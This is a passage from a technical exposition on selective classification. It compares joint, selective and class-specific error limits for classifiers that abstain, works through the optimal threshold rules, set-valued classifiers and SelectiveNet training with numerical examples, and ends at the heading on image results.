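If all we know is that a system is wrong on 20% of inputs, then $M$ could be 1, and the system must abstain on at least 11% of inputs to reach a 10% selective limit. Abstaining on 11% is enough only if the system would have answered every rejected input wrongly. In the label-noise case, $M=0.2$ and the bound is 100%, so the system would have to abstain on every input. Because the bound uses only the average and maximum error probability, it can identify hopeless targets early, but the abstention rate actually required is often much higher.

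### The uniform example in full

In the example from Gangrade and colleagues, where $X$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and $P(Y=1\mid X=x)=x$, the more probable class is wrong with probability

$$r(x)=\min(x,\,1-x).$$

The pointwise error is zero at the ends and one half in the middle. Its average, 1/4, is the lowest error any classifier can reach if it must answer every input.

For a system that accepts inputs within $t$ of either end, with $t\le 1/2$, integrating $r(x)$ confirms the earlier rates:

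$$\phi=2t,\qquad J=\int_0^t x\,dx+\int_{1-t}^1(1-x)\,dx=t^2,\qquad S=\frac{t^2}{2t}=\frac t2.$$

A joint limit allows $t=\sqrt\varepsilon$, so coverage is $2\sqrt\varepsilon$. A selective limit allows $t=2\varepsilon$, so coverage is $4\varepsilon$. Both formulas hold up to $\varepsilon=1/4$, where the system can answer every input.

| Limit $\varepsilon$ | Coverage under the joint limit | Selective risk of that system | Coverage under the selective limit |
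|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| 4% | 40% | 10% | 16% |
| 9% | 60% | 15% | 36% |
| 25% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

At a 1% limit, the joint criterion permits five times as much coverage as the selective one. Out of 10,000 inputs, the system with 1% joint error answers 2,000 and gets 100 wrong, while the system with 1% selective risk answers 400 and gets 4 wrong. At a 0.01% limit, the joint criterion permits fifty times as much coverage, so the choice between the two rates matters most for very low error targets.

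### The best rule under each limit

Accepting the two outer intervals is the best the system can do, as assumed in the table. The reason also applies to other problems.

The choice of $f$ is simple. Whatever the acceptance rule, predicting the most probable class makes $r(x)$ as small as possible at every input, which helps under both limits. What remains is to choose $g$. Let $g^*$ accept every input with $r(x)<\gamma$ and reject every input with $r(x)>\gamma$, and compare it with any other rule $g$. At every input,

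$$\big(g^*(x)-g(x)\big)\big(\gamma-r(x)\big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

Where $r(x)$ is below $\gamma$, $g^*$ is 1 and neither factor is negative. Where it is above $\gamma$, $g^*$ is 0 and neither factor is positive. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$\gamma\,(\phi^*-\phi)\ \ge\ J^*-J.$$

For the joint limit, we choose $\gamma$ so that $g^*$ meets the limit with equality, $J^*=\varepsilon$. Any other rule that meets the limit has $J\le\varepsilon$, so the right-hand side is nonnegative and $\phi^*\ge\phi$, which means that no such rule has higher coverage than $g^*$.

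For the selective limit, choose $\gamma$ so that the account balances, $J^*=\varepsilon\phi^*$. A feasible competitor has $J\le\varepsilon\phi$. The right-hand side is then at least $\varepsilon(\phi^*-\phi)$, which leaves

$$(\gamma-\varepsilon)(\phi^*-\phi)\ \ge\ 0.$$

If the accepted inputs vary in $r(x)$ and average $\varepsilon$, some of them must be above $\varepsilon$. So $\gamma>\varepsilon$, and again $\phi^*\ge\phi$.

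Under both limits, then, the best system accepts inputs in order of increasing $r(x)$, but where it stops depends on the limit. In the uniform example with a 1% limit, it stops at $r(x)=10\%$ under the joint limit and at $r(x)=2\%$ under the selective limit.

Both stopping points are above the limit. Of the inputs that the selective rule accepts, half have a pointwise error below 1% and half have one between 1% and 2%. The lower errors offset the higher ones, which keeps the average within the limit. A selective limit of 1% therefore allows some accepted patients to have more than a 1% chance of a wrong answer. A designer who wants to guarantee at most a 1% chance for each accepted patient must reject every input with $r(x)>1\%$, which is Chow's rule with $c=0.01$. Coverage in the example then drops from 4% to 2%.

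Bai and Jin recommend a joint limit when there is a fixed risk budget, and a selective limit when only low-risk cases should be accepted. However, a selective limit constrains only the average risk of the accepted cases. If $r(x)$ varies widely, a large group of very safe inputs can offset a few whose risk is far above the limit.

### One family of optimal rules

Franc and colleagues prove that three problems have solutions of the same form: minimizing total cost when each abstention has a price, maximizing coverage under a selective limit, and minimizing selective risk at a required coverage. In each case an optimal system predicts the most probable class and uses the acceptance rule

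$$g(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r(x)<\gamma,\\ \nu & \text{if } r(x)=\gamma,\\ 0 & \text{if } r(x)>\gamma,\end{cases}$$

where $\nu$ is a probability between 0 and 1. The argument above adds the joint limit to the list. The result for $g$ also holds if $f$ is some other fixed predictor, such as a trained network, provided that $r(x)$ is the pointwise error of that predictor.

The problems differ in how their parameters determine $\gamma$. With a penalty $c$ for each rejection, $\gamma=c$. With a selective limit $\varepsilon$, Franc and colleagues write $\gamma=\varepsilon+b$, where $b$ is how far above $\varepsilon$ the threshold on $r(x)$ can be set before the average over accepted inputs exceeds $\varepsilon$. Finding $b$ requires knowing the distribution of $r(X)$. In the uniform example, $b=\varepsilon$ and every parameter has a simple formula. The last column of this table gives the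 settings that all produce the same system, with $\gamma=0.1$.

| What the designer sets | Threshold $\gamma$ in the uniform example | Setting that gives $\gamma=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an abstention, $c$ | $c$ | 0.1 |
| Limit on joint error, $\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 1% |
| Limit on selective risk, $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | 5% |
| Required coverage, $\kappa$ | $\kappa/2$ | 20% |

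When a designer fixes coverage, joint error is a constant multiple of selective risk, so the same system minimizes both.

The error limit that corresponds to a given abstention penalty depends on the population. In Chow's example with two bell curves, the system with a penalty of $c=0.1$ answered 479 of 1,000 inputs and got 18 wrong. That system is also optimal for a limit of about 1.8% on joint error, or a little under 4% on selective risk. If the averages of the two classes were one standard deviation apart instead of two, the optimal system at the same penalty would answer about 48 inputs and get 3 or 4 wrong. Joint error would fall to about 0.35%, but selective risk would rise to about 7%. So a penalty that keeps selective risk below 4% may no longer do so when the cases get harder.

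A limit on error also implies how many abstentions count as much as one error. Raising the threshold slightly above $\gamma$ adds inputs that the system gets wrong with probability $\gamma$, so joint error grows by $\gamma$ times the added coverage. In the uniform example, going from 20% to 21% coverage raises joint error from 1% to about 1.1%. A 1% joint limit there gives $\gamma=0.1$, which in effect treats one error as equal to ten abstentions. A 1% selective limit gives $\gamma=0.02$, so one error equals fifty abstentions. If that trade-off looks absurd for the application, the limit is probably wrong. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) uses the general relation between errors and rejections to compute the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds.

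### Ties at the threshold

The probability $\nu$ matters when many inputs have exactly the same pointwise error. Suppose half of all inputs have $r(x)=1\%$, the other half have $r(x)=5\%$, and the selective limit is 2%. Answering only the easy half gives a selective risk of 1%, while answering everything gives 3%. The best system answers the easy half and a third of the hard half, for a coverage of 67%. Each easy input is one percentage point below the limit and each hard input is three points above it, so the system can answer one hard input for every three easy ones.

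When $\gamma>\varepsilon$ and the threshold falls on such a tie, the general formula is

$$\nu=\frac{E\big[(\varepsilon-r(X))\,\mathbf 1\{r(X)<\gamma\}\big]}{(\gamma-\varepsilon)\,P(r(X)=\gamma)}.$$

A 2% joint limit would permit answering all of the easy half, which uses 0.5 percentage points, and 60% of the hard half, which uses the remaining 1.5, for a coverage of 80%. With an abstention penalty of $c=0.05$, answering a hard input has the same expected loss as abstaining, so answering any share of the hard inputs is optimal. Franc and Prusa emphasize that the designer can treat such ties arbitrarily under a penalty, but that the share matters under a selective limit.

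The optimality conditions fix only the total probability of acceptance among the tied inputs, so the system could accept any third of them by a fixed rule instead of choosing at random. Franc and Prusa expect ties to have little effect in practice, because inputs exactly at the threshold usually have little or no probability when measurements are continuous. Ties are more common when software rounds the score or the input consists of a few categories.

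### What the ranking depends on

Any score that preserves the order of $r(x)$ can replace it in these rules. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reaches the same ordering from hypothesis testing. It treats accepting an input as a test of whether the prediction is correct and applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best test between two hypotheses. The best score is then the likelihood ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$, which compares how common an input like $x$ is among correct and among wrong predictions. By Bayes' rule, with $R$ again the error over all inputs,

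$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}=\frac{1-r(x)}{r(x)}\cdot\frac{R}{1-R},$$

which falls as $r(x)$ rises.

A score that looks reasonable may still rank inputs in the wrong order. *Learning to predict with a guaranteed error* shows this on two artificial problems, each with five classes arranged in a circle. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with linear boundaries, made the predictions, and its largest output was the confidence score. This score worked reasonably well when each class formed a round cloud of points. It failed completely when the clouds were stretched along the circle, although a different linear score did not. A score that misorders the inputs near the stopping point cannot achieve the maximum coverage possible under either limit.

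The order itself can change if some answers are worth more than others. Bai and Jin let the designer assign a reward to each accepted input, such as a higher one for a novel drug candidate. Write $l(x)$ for the expected loss at $x$ and $v(x)$ for the expected reward. They show that, as the data grow, the best ranking is by

$$\frac{l(x)}{v(x)}\ \text{ under a joint limit}, \qquad \frac{l(x)-\varepsilon}{v(x)}\ \text{ under a selective limit},$$

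with the lowest values first. If all rewards are equal, both rankings reduce to the order of $l(x)$. Otherwise they may disagree. Suppose the limit is 5%, candidate A has an expected loss of 4% and a reward of 0.2, and candidate B has an expected loss of 10% and a reward of 1. The joint ranking puts B first, because it uses less of the budget per unit of reward. The selective ranking puts A first, because A is below the limit and so makes room for others. Bai and Jin found that allowing for rewards seldom changed the ranking much on real data, though it did in some of their simulations.

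Franc and colleagues also let different mistakes have different losses. If a missed cancer counts twenty times as much as a false alarm, the system predicts the label with the lowest expected loss, and $r(x)$ becomes that expected loss. One ranking is still enough to decide which inputs to accept, because the losses add up to a single number. It is no longer enough when each class has its own limit, because an input can use up much of one class's error allowance and almost none of another's.

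## What a separate limit for each class permits

When each of two classes has its own error limit, wrong "positive" answers count only against the limit for negatives, because they occur only on negative inputs. Wrong "negative" answers likewise count only against the limit for positives. Lei posed the resulting optimization problem in 2014.

### Candidate regions and their overlap

Let $C_0$ be the candidate region for negatives (class 0) and $C_1$ the one for positives (class 1). As described earlier, the system abstains only in the ambiguous region, where the two overlap. Lei's problem is to make this region as small as possible:

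$$\min_{C_0,\,C_1}\ P(X\in C_0\cap C_1)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(X\notin C_k\mid Y=k)\le\varepsilon_k\ \ (k=0,1),\qquad C_0\cup C_1=\mathcal X.$$

Under the last condition, every input lies in at least one region, so the constraint on $C_k$ is exactly a limit on the class error $E_k$.

Lei (2016), in *Set-valued Classification with Confidence*, also describes the regions as a set of hypothesis tests. For each new input, the system tests the hypothesis that the input came from class 0 and the hypothesis that it came from class 1. The region $C_k$ contains the inputs for which the test does not reject class $k$. The system answers "positive" if it rejects only the negative class, and abstains if it rejects neither.

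Neyman–Pearson classification, an older approach, limits the error in one class and minimizes the error in the other while answering every input. According to Kalan and colleagues, controlling the error in both classes requires abstaining on some inputs.

### The Neyman–Pearson argument

The solution comes from a classical lemma about choosing a region under a constraint. Let $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ be the densities of the inputs within each class, and write $P_0$ and $P_1$ for probabilities within each class. Suppose $C_1$ must contain at least a share $1-\varepsilon_1$ of the positives. Among all such regions, the one with the fewest negatives is

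$$C_1^*=\{x:\ p_1(x)/p_0(x)\ge t\},$$

with $t$ set so that $C_1^*$ contains exactly $1-\varepsilon_1$ of the positives. It includes the inputs that offer the most positives per negative first, and stops when it has enough.

To prove this, compare $C_1^*$ with any other region $C$ that meets the requirement. At every input,

$$\big(\mathbf 1\{x\in C_1^*\}-\mathbf 1\{x\in C\}\big)\big(p_1(x)-t\,p_0(x)\big)\ \ge\ 0,$$

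because the second factor is non-negative inside $C_1^*$ and negative outside it. Integrating gives

$$P_1(C_1^*)-P_1(C)\ \ge\ t\,\big(P_0(C_1^*)-P_0(C)\big).$$

The left-hand side is at most zero, since $C$ contains at least as many positives as $C_1^*$. So $P_0(C_1^*)\le P_0(C)$.

The lemma turns into a statement about abstention once we count the negatives in $C_1$. The system either abstains on them or wrongly calls them positive, so

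$$P_0(\text{abstain})=P_0(C_1)-E_0\ \ge\ P_0(C_1^*)-\varepsilon_0.$$

The same holds for positives with the roles reversed. If $C_0^*$ and $C_1^*$ together cover the input space, they reach both lower bounds, so the same pair of regions gives the fewest abstentions among negatives and among positives. It therefore remains the best pair however common each class is.

By Bayes' rule, the probability $\eta(x)=P(Y=1\mid X=x)$ rises with $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$. The regions can therefore be written with one threshold per class:

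$$C_1^*=\{x:\ \eta(x)\ge t_1\},\qquad C_0^*=\{x:\ 1-\eta(x)\ge t_0\}.$$

The system answers "negative" when $\eta(x)$ is below $t_1$, answers "positive" when it is above $1-t_0$, and abstains in between. Each threshold is a quantile of $\eta(x)$ within one class. For a 5% limit on error among positives, $t_1$ is the value that 5% of positives fall below. With 200 labelled positives, the threshold would go just above the tenth-lowest score, or slightly lower to allow for sampling error. This step does not use the negatives. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order as $\eta(x)$ gives the same regions.

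### Two bell curves

The two classes in Chow's example follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. If the system must answer every input and treats the classes equally, the boundary is at 1 and each class has a 15.9% error rate.

If both class errors are limited to 5%, the region for negatives must contain 95% of them, so it extends up to 1.645. By symmetry, the region for positives starts at $2-1.645=0.355$. The system abstains between 0.355 and 1.645. This range includes 31% of each class, so total abstention is 31% at any class frequency.

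This requires equal limits. If the limit were 1% for positives and stayed at 5% for negatives, the region for positives would start at $-0.326$, and the system would abstain on 58% of negatives and 35% of positives. The best regions still would not depend on the class frequencies, but the total abstention rate would.

Suppose positives make up 1% of inputs, and both limits are 5%. Out of 10,000 inputs, the system would on average produce these results:

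| | Answered "negative" | Answered "positive" | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 6,323 | 495 | 3,082 | 9,900 |
| Truly positive | 5 | 64 | 31 | 100 |

Both class errors are 5%, as required. But the system answers only 6,887 inputs and gets 500 of them wrong, so selective risk is 7.3%. Of the 559 "positive" answers, 495 (about 89%) are wrong.

When the classes are equally common, the system abstains if $\eta(x)$, the probability of a positive, is between 22% and 78%. When positives are 1% of inputs, the same interval of measurements corresponds to probabilities between 0.28% and 3.5%. The system therefore answers "positive" for some inputs that are more than 96% likely to be negative, and abstains on inputs that it could call negative with at most a 3.5% chance of error. Under a joint or selective limit, the best system always predicts the more probable class when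 it answers. Under separate class limits it may not, because when positives are rare, a missed positive uses up far more of its class's allowance than a false alarm does.

### Limits loose enough to leave a gap

With both limits at 20%, the region for negatives needs to extend only to 0.84 and the region for positives can start at 1.16. The regions no longer overlap, leaving a gap between them. The system does not need to abstain, because a single boundary anywhere in the gap keeps both class errors within 20%. In this example, it must abstain only when the common limit is below 15.9%. It must then abstain on 14% of inputs at a 10% limit and 62% at a 1% limit.

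*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) shows that with two classes, a gap and an overlap cannot both occur. An input in both regions satisfies $\eta(x)\ge t_1$ and $1-\eta(x)\ge t_0$, so $t_0+t_1\le1$, while an input in neither satisfies $\eta(x)<t_1$ and $1-\eta(x)<t_0$, so $t_0+t_1>1$.

Kalan and colleagues assign the gap to class 0, which creates no abstentions and cannot raise either class error above its limit. Sadinle and colleagues object that giving the gap to an arbitrary class hides useful information. A gap means the classes are well separated relative to the limits, so the designer could have set lower limits. The gap may also contain the hardest inputs. In the example with two bell curves, if the classes are equally common, even the more probable label is wrong for 42% to 50% of inputs at each point in the gap.

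If the limits match how much error the application can tolerate, there is no reason to abstain on these inputs. But if someone chose 20% only because it is a round number, the gap is a good reason to try a stricter limit before assigning labels.

### Which systems satisfy which limits

For a common level $\varepsilon$, let $\mathcal F_C(\varepsilon)$ be the feasible set for class limits, which contains every selective classifier with $E_k\le\varepsilon$ for all $k$. Since joint error is the average of the class errors weighted by class frequency,

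$$\mathcal F_C(\varepsilon)\subset\mathcal F_J(\varepsilon).$$

The feasible set for a selective limit is also inside $\mathcal F_J(\varepsilon)$, but neither it nor the feasible set for class limits contains the other. In the bell-curve example with 1% positives, the system above meets 5% class limits but has a selective risk of 7.3%. A system that always answers "negative" has a selective risk of 1% but misses every positive. Class limits, like the joint limit they imply, guarantee a selective risk of at most $\varepsilon$ only at full coverage.

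A system can meet class limits, like a joint limit, by abstaining at random. Suppose the measurement carries no information about the class. The system can answer "positive" for a random 5% of inputs, answer "negative" for another random 5%, and abstain on the rest. Both class errors are then 5%, but half of the answers are wrong if the classes are equally common. Limits of $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ always allow a coverage of at least $\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1$, even if the data are useless. A coverage of 10% under two 5% limits is therefore not evidence that a classifier has learned anything.

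A system can also satisfy the limit for a rare class by never predicting that class. Suppose the system in the bell-curve example answers "negative" below 0.355 and abstains on everything else. It makes no errors on negatives, and its class error for positives is still 5%. But it never identifies a positive, because it labels that 5% "negative" and abstains on the rest.

Minimizing abstention pushes the system away from this solution, though for a poor reason when positives are rare. Adding back the "positive" answers raises coverage from 63.3% to 68.9%, but 495 of every 559 extra answers are false alarms, so a clinic may well prefer the lower coverage.

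### Conditioning on acceptance as well

Lin and colleagues instead limit accepted class error, $A_k=E_k/\phi_k$. Abstaining on most of a class then no longer helps, because the errors are divided by the few inputs that remain. The system that never answers "positive" has an accepted class error of 100% for positives, since all the positives it accepts are wrong. (A denominator of zero still needs a separate rule.)

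These limits are the strictest considered here, apart from limits on the error per predicted class. Since $E_k\le A_k$, they imply the class limits at the same level. Selective risk is an average of the $A_k$, so they also imply the selective limit, which in turn implies the joint limit.

For the two bell curves, limiting the error among accepted inputs to 5% in each class moves the boundaries out to 0.09 and 1.91. Abstention rises from 31% to 43%, again at any class frequency. The table compares four systems when positives are 1% of inputs.

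| System | Coverage | Joint error | Selective risk | Class error, positives | Accepted class error, positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest abstentions under 5% class limits | 68.9% | 5.0% | 7.3% | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| Same, but abstains instead of answering "positive" | 63.3% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Always answers "negative" | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fewest abstentions under 5% accepted class limits | 56.5% | 2.8% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 5.0% |

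Even in the last system, 84% of "positive" answers are wrong. No limit on the error rate within each true class can prevent this when a class is rare enough.

Conditioning on acceptance also makes some targets impossible. If the measurement gives no information about the class and a share $q$ of the answers are "positive", the accepted class error is $q$ for negatives and $1-q$ for positives. These sum to one, so they cannot both be below 50%. Limits of 5% on the error among all inputs in each class would let the same system answer a tenth of its inputs.

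Another drawback is that the thresholds now depend on each other. Moving the threshold for "positive" changes how many positives the system accepts, and so the denominator of their error rate. Taking a quantile within each class therefore no longer gives the right thresholds. Lin and colleagues search for them by adjusting one at a time, with a heavy penalty when a class's error rate exceeds its target.

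Hanczar and Dougherty faced the same difficulty in 2008. They set a target for each class and alternate between the two thresholds, moving each as far as its target allows, until neither can move further. Their error rate for each class differs slightly from accepted class error, but it also depends on both thresholds. They note that the problem may have no solution.

Their experiments show how quickly abstention can grow as the error target tightens. On the artificial data mentioned earlier, modelled on colon tumours, a classifier that answered everything had an error of 15%. With a 15% target, their method still rejected 12% of inputs, because half of the training data was set aside to choose thresholds, which left a weaker classifier. With a 5% target, it rejected 91%. The two bell curves have a similar error without abstention, 15.9%, but need far less abstention to reach 5%. The error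 rate at full coverage is therefore a poor guide to how much abstention a strict limit requires, because that depends on how many inputs the score can place far from the boundary.

The problem was worse on real breast-cancer data. The task was to predict whether a patient's prognosis was good or poor, and the ordinary classifier did no better than always predicting the more common class. With a 20% error target, the method failed to produce a classifier in 75% of attempts. The classifiers it did produce rejected more than 85% of patients and still had an error of at least 28%.

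Lin and colleagues examined what happens when a designer limits class error but cares about accepted class error. They used Sadinle and colleagues' method to set class error targets of 15% for heart recordings and 10% for their other tasks, then measured how far accepted class error exceeded those targets.

| Data | Average excess with class limits | Average excess with accepted class limits |
|---|---|---|
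| Sleep stages (ISRUC) | 4.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Sleep stages (Sleep-EDF) | 7.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Heart rhythms | 21.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Chest X-rays | 6.4 points | 3.7 points |

For the X-rays, the difference could be due to chance, since some classes were small and abstention made them even smaller. Sadinle and colleagues' method was designed to limit a different rate, so the large excess for heart rhythms does not mean that it failed.

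### More than two classes

With $K$ classes there are $K$ candidate regions, and an input may lie in several of them. Let $H(x)$ be the set of labels whose regions contain $x$. Sadinle and colleagues call this a set-valued classifier and choose the regions to make the average number of labels as small as possible:

$$\min_H\ E\,|H(X)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(k\notin H(X)\mid Y=k)\le\varepsilon_k\ \text{ for every }k.$$

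They call the solution the least ambiguous set-valued classifier with bounded error levels. The problem is easy to solve because the average number of labels is a sum with one term per class,

$$E\,|H(X)|=\sum_{k=1}^K P(X\in C_k).$$

Each region appears in one term and one constraint, so the designer can choose each region separately. The Neyman–Pearson argument, with the density of all inputs in place of $p_0$, gives

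$$C_k=\{x:\ P(Y=k\mid X=x)\ge t_k\}.$$

The threshold $t_k$ is again the $\varepsilon_k$ quantile of that probability among inputs of class $k$. For every class at once, the same regions also minimize the chance that the class's label appears on an input from another class.

If the designer limits only the overall chance of leaving out the true label, the best rule uses one threshold for all classes, which can treat them very unequally. Sadinle and colleagues tested rules of this kind on 4,177 abalones, grouped by age into young, middle and old. One classifier either named a single group or abstained, and an abstention counted as a set of all three labels. Its prediction sets contained the true label for 90% of the abalones overall, but for 95.5% of the young, 78% of the middle group and 93.9% of the old. It therefore misclassified 22% of the middle group and about 5% of the others.

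With three or more classes, some inputs may lie in several regions while others lie in none. Sadinle and colleagues offer two ways to label the inputs that lie in none. The first gives them the label from an ordinary classifier. The second lowers the thresholds in small steps, each time choosing the class for which the step adds the fewest labels overall, until the thresholds sum to at most one. Every input then gets at least one label, because its class probabilities sum to one and cannot all be below their thresholds.

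On the iris data, which covers three species of flower, the second method with 2% limits gave initial thresholds of 0.999, 0.585 and 0.660. These left gaps outside every class's region. The final thresholds were 0.376, 0.203 and 0.411, and only one of the 150 flowers received two labels. Lowering a class's threshold only enlarges its region, so every class kept at least the protection it had before.

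### Small sets and few abstentions

With two classes, once every input has at least one label, the average number of labels is one plus the abstention rate, so minimizing either minimizes the other. Gangrade and colleagues argue that this equivalence fails with more classes. Their main objection is that an empty set has size zero and a single answer has size one, so minimizing the average size favours empty sets over answers. Requiring at least one label for every input removes that incentive, but they point out that size still doesn't match abstention, because a set of two labels and a set of ten each count as one abstention.

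To see the conflict, suppose there are 1,000 inputs from each of three classes. The system cannot tell the inputs within group A apart, or those within group B, but it recognizes all the others perfectly.

| Group | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 275 | 275 | 50 | 600 |
| B | 450 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Clear inputs | 275 | 725 | 900 | 1,900 |

Suppose also that the region for class 3 may leave out 50 inputs (5% of that class) and that the other regions may leave out none. The designer can drop label 3 from group A or from group B.

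Dropping label 3 from A gives the sets {1, 2} on A and {1, 3} on B. The average set has 1.37 labels, and the system abstains on both groups, which together make up 37% of inputs. Dropping label 3 from B instead gives {1, 2, 3} on A and the single answer 1 on B. The average rises to 1.40 labels, but the system abstains on only 20% of inputs. Sadinle and colleagues' rule drops the label from A, where class 3 is less probable.

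That choice wastes the error allowance. The 50 inputs of class 3 in group A go to an expert, so the system never answers them wrongly, yet they count as missed under the constraint. If abstentions are what matters, a system that abstains on an input should keep every label in the set. This adds no abstentions and saves the allowance for inputs where it permits a definite answer. Gangrade and colleagues do the same when they convert a selective classifier into a set-valued one, replacing each abstention with the set of all labels.

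Sadinle and colleagues' results on handwritten postcode digits show a similar effect. They compared their classifier with one that either gave one digit or abstained, both with a prediction-set coverage of 98%. Their classifier gave an average of 1.27 labels per image and the other gave 2.09, counting an abstention as ten labels, which implies that the other abstained on about 12% of images. The counts of how often each pair of digits appeared together imply that Sadinle and colleagues' classifier gave more than one label to at least 389 of the 2,007 images, or 19%. It produced smaller sets on average but would have sent more images to a person. The comparison is not quite even, because only their classifier had a limit for each digit. The result also seems sensitive to the details of the procedure, since Lei's slides describe a run on the same digits with the same 5% limits in which only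 89 images got more than one label.

Lin and colleagues distinguish between minimizing size-ambiguity, the average number of labels, and minimizing chance-ambiguity, the probability of more than one label. Their main experiments minimize chance-ambiguity because, they argue, an expert usually has to step in whenever the system is uncertain, however short the list. They still use one threshold per class because this form is simple and less likely to overfit, although it is not always optimal for minimizing chance-ambiguity.

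A short list of possible labels can still help the expert who takes over. Lin and colleagues asked a neurologist to rate label sets for 50 sleep recordings from 1 to 5, with lower marks for sets that missed a likely stage or included needless ones. Sets from class-specific thresholds averaged 3.86, compared with 3.42 for sets from a single threshold that gave the same number of definite answers. If the expert takes as long to read a recording with a list of two stages as with a list of five, the designer should minimize abstentions. If a shorter list saves time, average set size is a better measure of the expert's remaining work.

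## Training a network to lower error among accepted inputs

Softmax response takes its score from a network trained to minimize the average loss over all inputs, including those on which the finished system will abstain. Because a network has limited capacity, fitting those inputs may make it less accurate on the ones it accepts. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to an exam on ten topics in which each student answers five questions of their choice. A student who studied only the five easiest topics may do better than one who studied all ten.

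The network SelectiveNet learns the predictor and the acceptance rule together. The designer fixes a required coverage $\kappa$, then trains the network to minimize selective risk at that coverage.

### Three heads on one body

SelectiveNet has a shared body, a stack of layers that turns each input into a list of features. Three small output networks, called heads, take those features as input. The prediction head gives class probabilities through a softmax, and its top class is the answer $f(x)$. The selection head gives a confidence score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1. The auxiliary head gives a second set of class probabilities, used only in training.

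A yes-or-no acceptance decision has no useful gradient, so in training $s(x)$ acts as a weight. Let $\ell_i$ be the prediction head's cross-entropy loss on example $i$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true class. For a batch of $m$ examples, coverage and the loss among accepted inputs become

$$\hat\phi=\frac1m\sum_i s_i,\qquad \bar\ell=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

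The second expression is selective risk with cross-entropy in place of the count of errors. The selective loss adds a penalty when coverage falls short:

$$L_{\text{sel}}=\bar\ell+\lambda\,\max(0,\ \kappa-\hat\phi)^2.$$

Finally, the total loss mixes in the auxiliary head's average loss over the whole batch:

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{sel}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{aux}}.$$

Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\lambda=32$ and $\alpha=0.5$ in all their image experiments.

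### The loss for a batch of four

Suppose the required coverage is 70% and a batch gives these values:

| Input | Probability of true class | Loss $\ell_i$ | Score $s_i$ | $s_i\ell_i$ | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.9 | 0.046 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.6 | 0.306 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.2 | 0.461 | 1.61 |
| Sum | | | 2.6 | 0.908 | 2.63 |

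Coverage is $2.6/4=65\%$, and the loss among accepted inputs is $0.908/2.6=0.349$. The shortfall of 0.05 adds a penalty of $32\times0.05^2=0.08$, which brings the selective loss to 0.429. The auxiliary loss averages 0.658, so the total is $0.5\times0.429+0.5\times0.658=0.54$.

Without the penalty, the network could lower $\bar\ell$ to 0.051 by accepting only input 1. Coverage would then be 25%, and the penalty at that coverage is 6.48, far more than the reduction in $\bar\ell$.

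The gradient shows which scores go up. Differentiating the selective loss, when coverage is below target, gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{sel}}}{\partial s_i}=\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{m\hat\phi}-\frac{2\lambda(\kappa-\hat\phi)}{m},$$

so training raises the score of every input with

$$\ell_i<\bar\ell+2\lambda\hat\phi\,(\kappa-\hat\phi).$$

In the batch, the right-hand side is 2.43, so training raises the score of even the badly misclassified input 4. If the shortfall were one percentage point and $\bar\ell$ were unchanged, the cut-off would be about 0.8, and training would raise the first three scores and lower the fourth. The cut-off lies above the average among accepted inputs, as it does for the optimal rule under a selective limit.

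### Why the auxiliary head is needed

The scores also determine how much the prediction head learns from each example. Input 4 has a weight of $0.2/2.6=7.7\%$ in $\bar\ell$, compared with 25% in ordinary training. The network therefore does little to fit input 4, so its loss stays high and its score falls further. This is dangerous early in training, when the features are still poor and inputs that look hard may not actually be hard.

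Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that without the auxiliary head, SelectiveNet would focus on a fraction $\kappa$ of the training set before it had learned accurate low-level features, and would overfit to the wrong subset. The auxiliary loss weights every example equally, so the shared body keeps learning from all of them. Weighting this loss too heavily is also harmful, because with $\alpha$ close to zero, nearly all training effort would go into a head whose predictions are not used after training.

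### Resetting the threshold after training

By default, SelectiveNet answers when $s(x)>0.5$. Its coverage can miss the target, partly because the loss averages soft scores. In the batch, soft coverage is 65%, but three of the four scores exceed 0.5, so actual coverage is 75%. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) describes how to remove this mismatch by accepting each training input at random with probability $s(x)$ and computing gradients from a smoothed version of that random decision.

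On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNets trained for 70% coverage answered 77.3% of test images, and those trained for 95% answered 91.0%. When Geifman and El-Yaniv used the training images to set a softmax response threshold for 70% coverage, the network answered only 60.2% of test images. Softmax response missed the target by more because a network's scores are too high on its training examples.

The remedy is to ignore 0.5 and choose the threshold on separate data. For 70% coverage, the designer sorts the scores of $n$ held-out inputs and puts the threshold at the 30th percentile. The inputs need no labels, because coverage does not depend on whether the answers are right. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true coverage is then within

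$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the target, provided that new inputs come from the same distribution. For 5,000 inputs and $\delta=0.05$, that is 1.9 percentage points. Geifman and El-Yaniv derive the formula from Hoeffding's inequality, which strictly covers a threshold fixed in advance, but the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same width for one chosen on the sample. The guarantee concerns coverage alone, and a guarantee on selective risk needs labels.

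### Results on images

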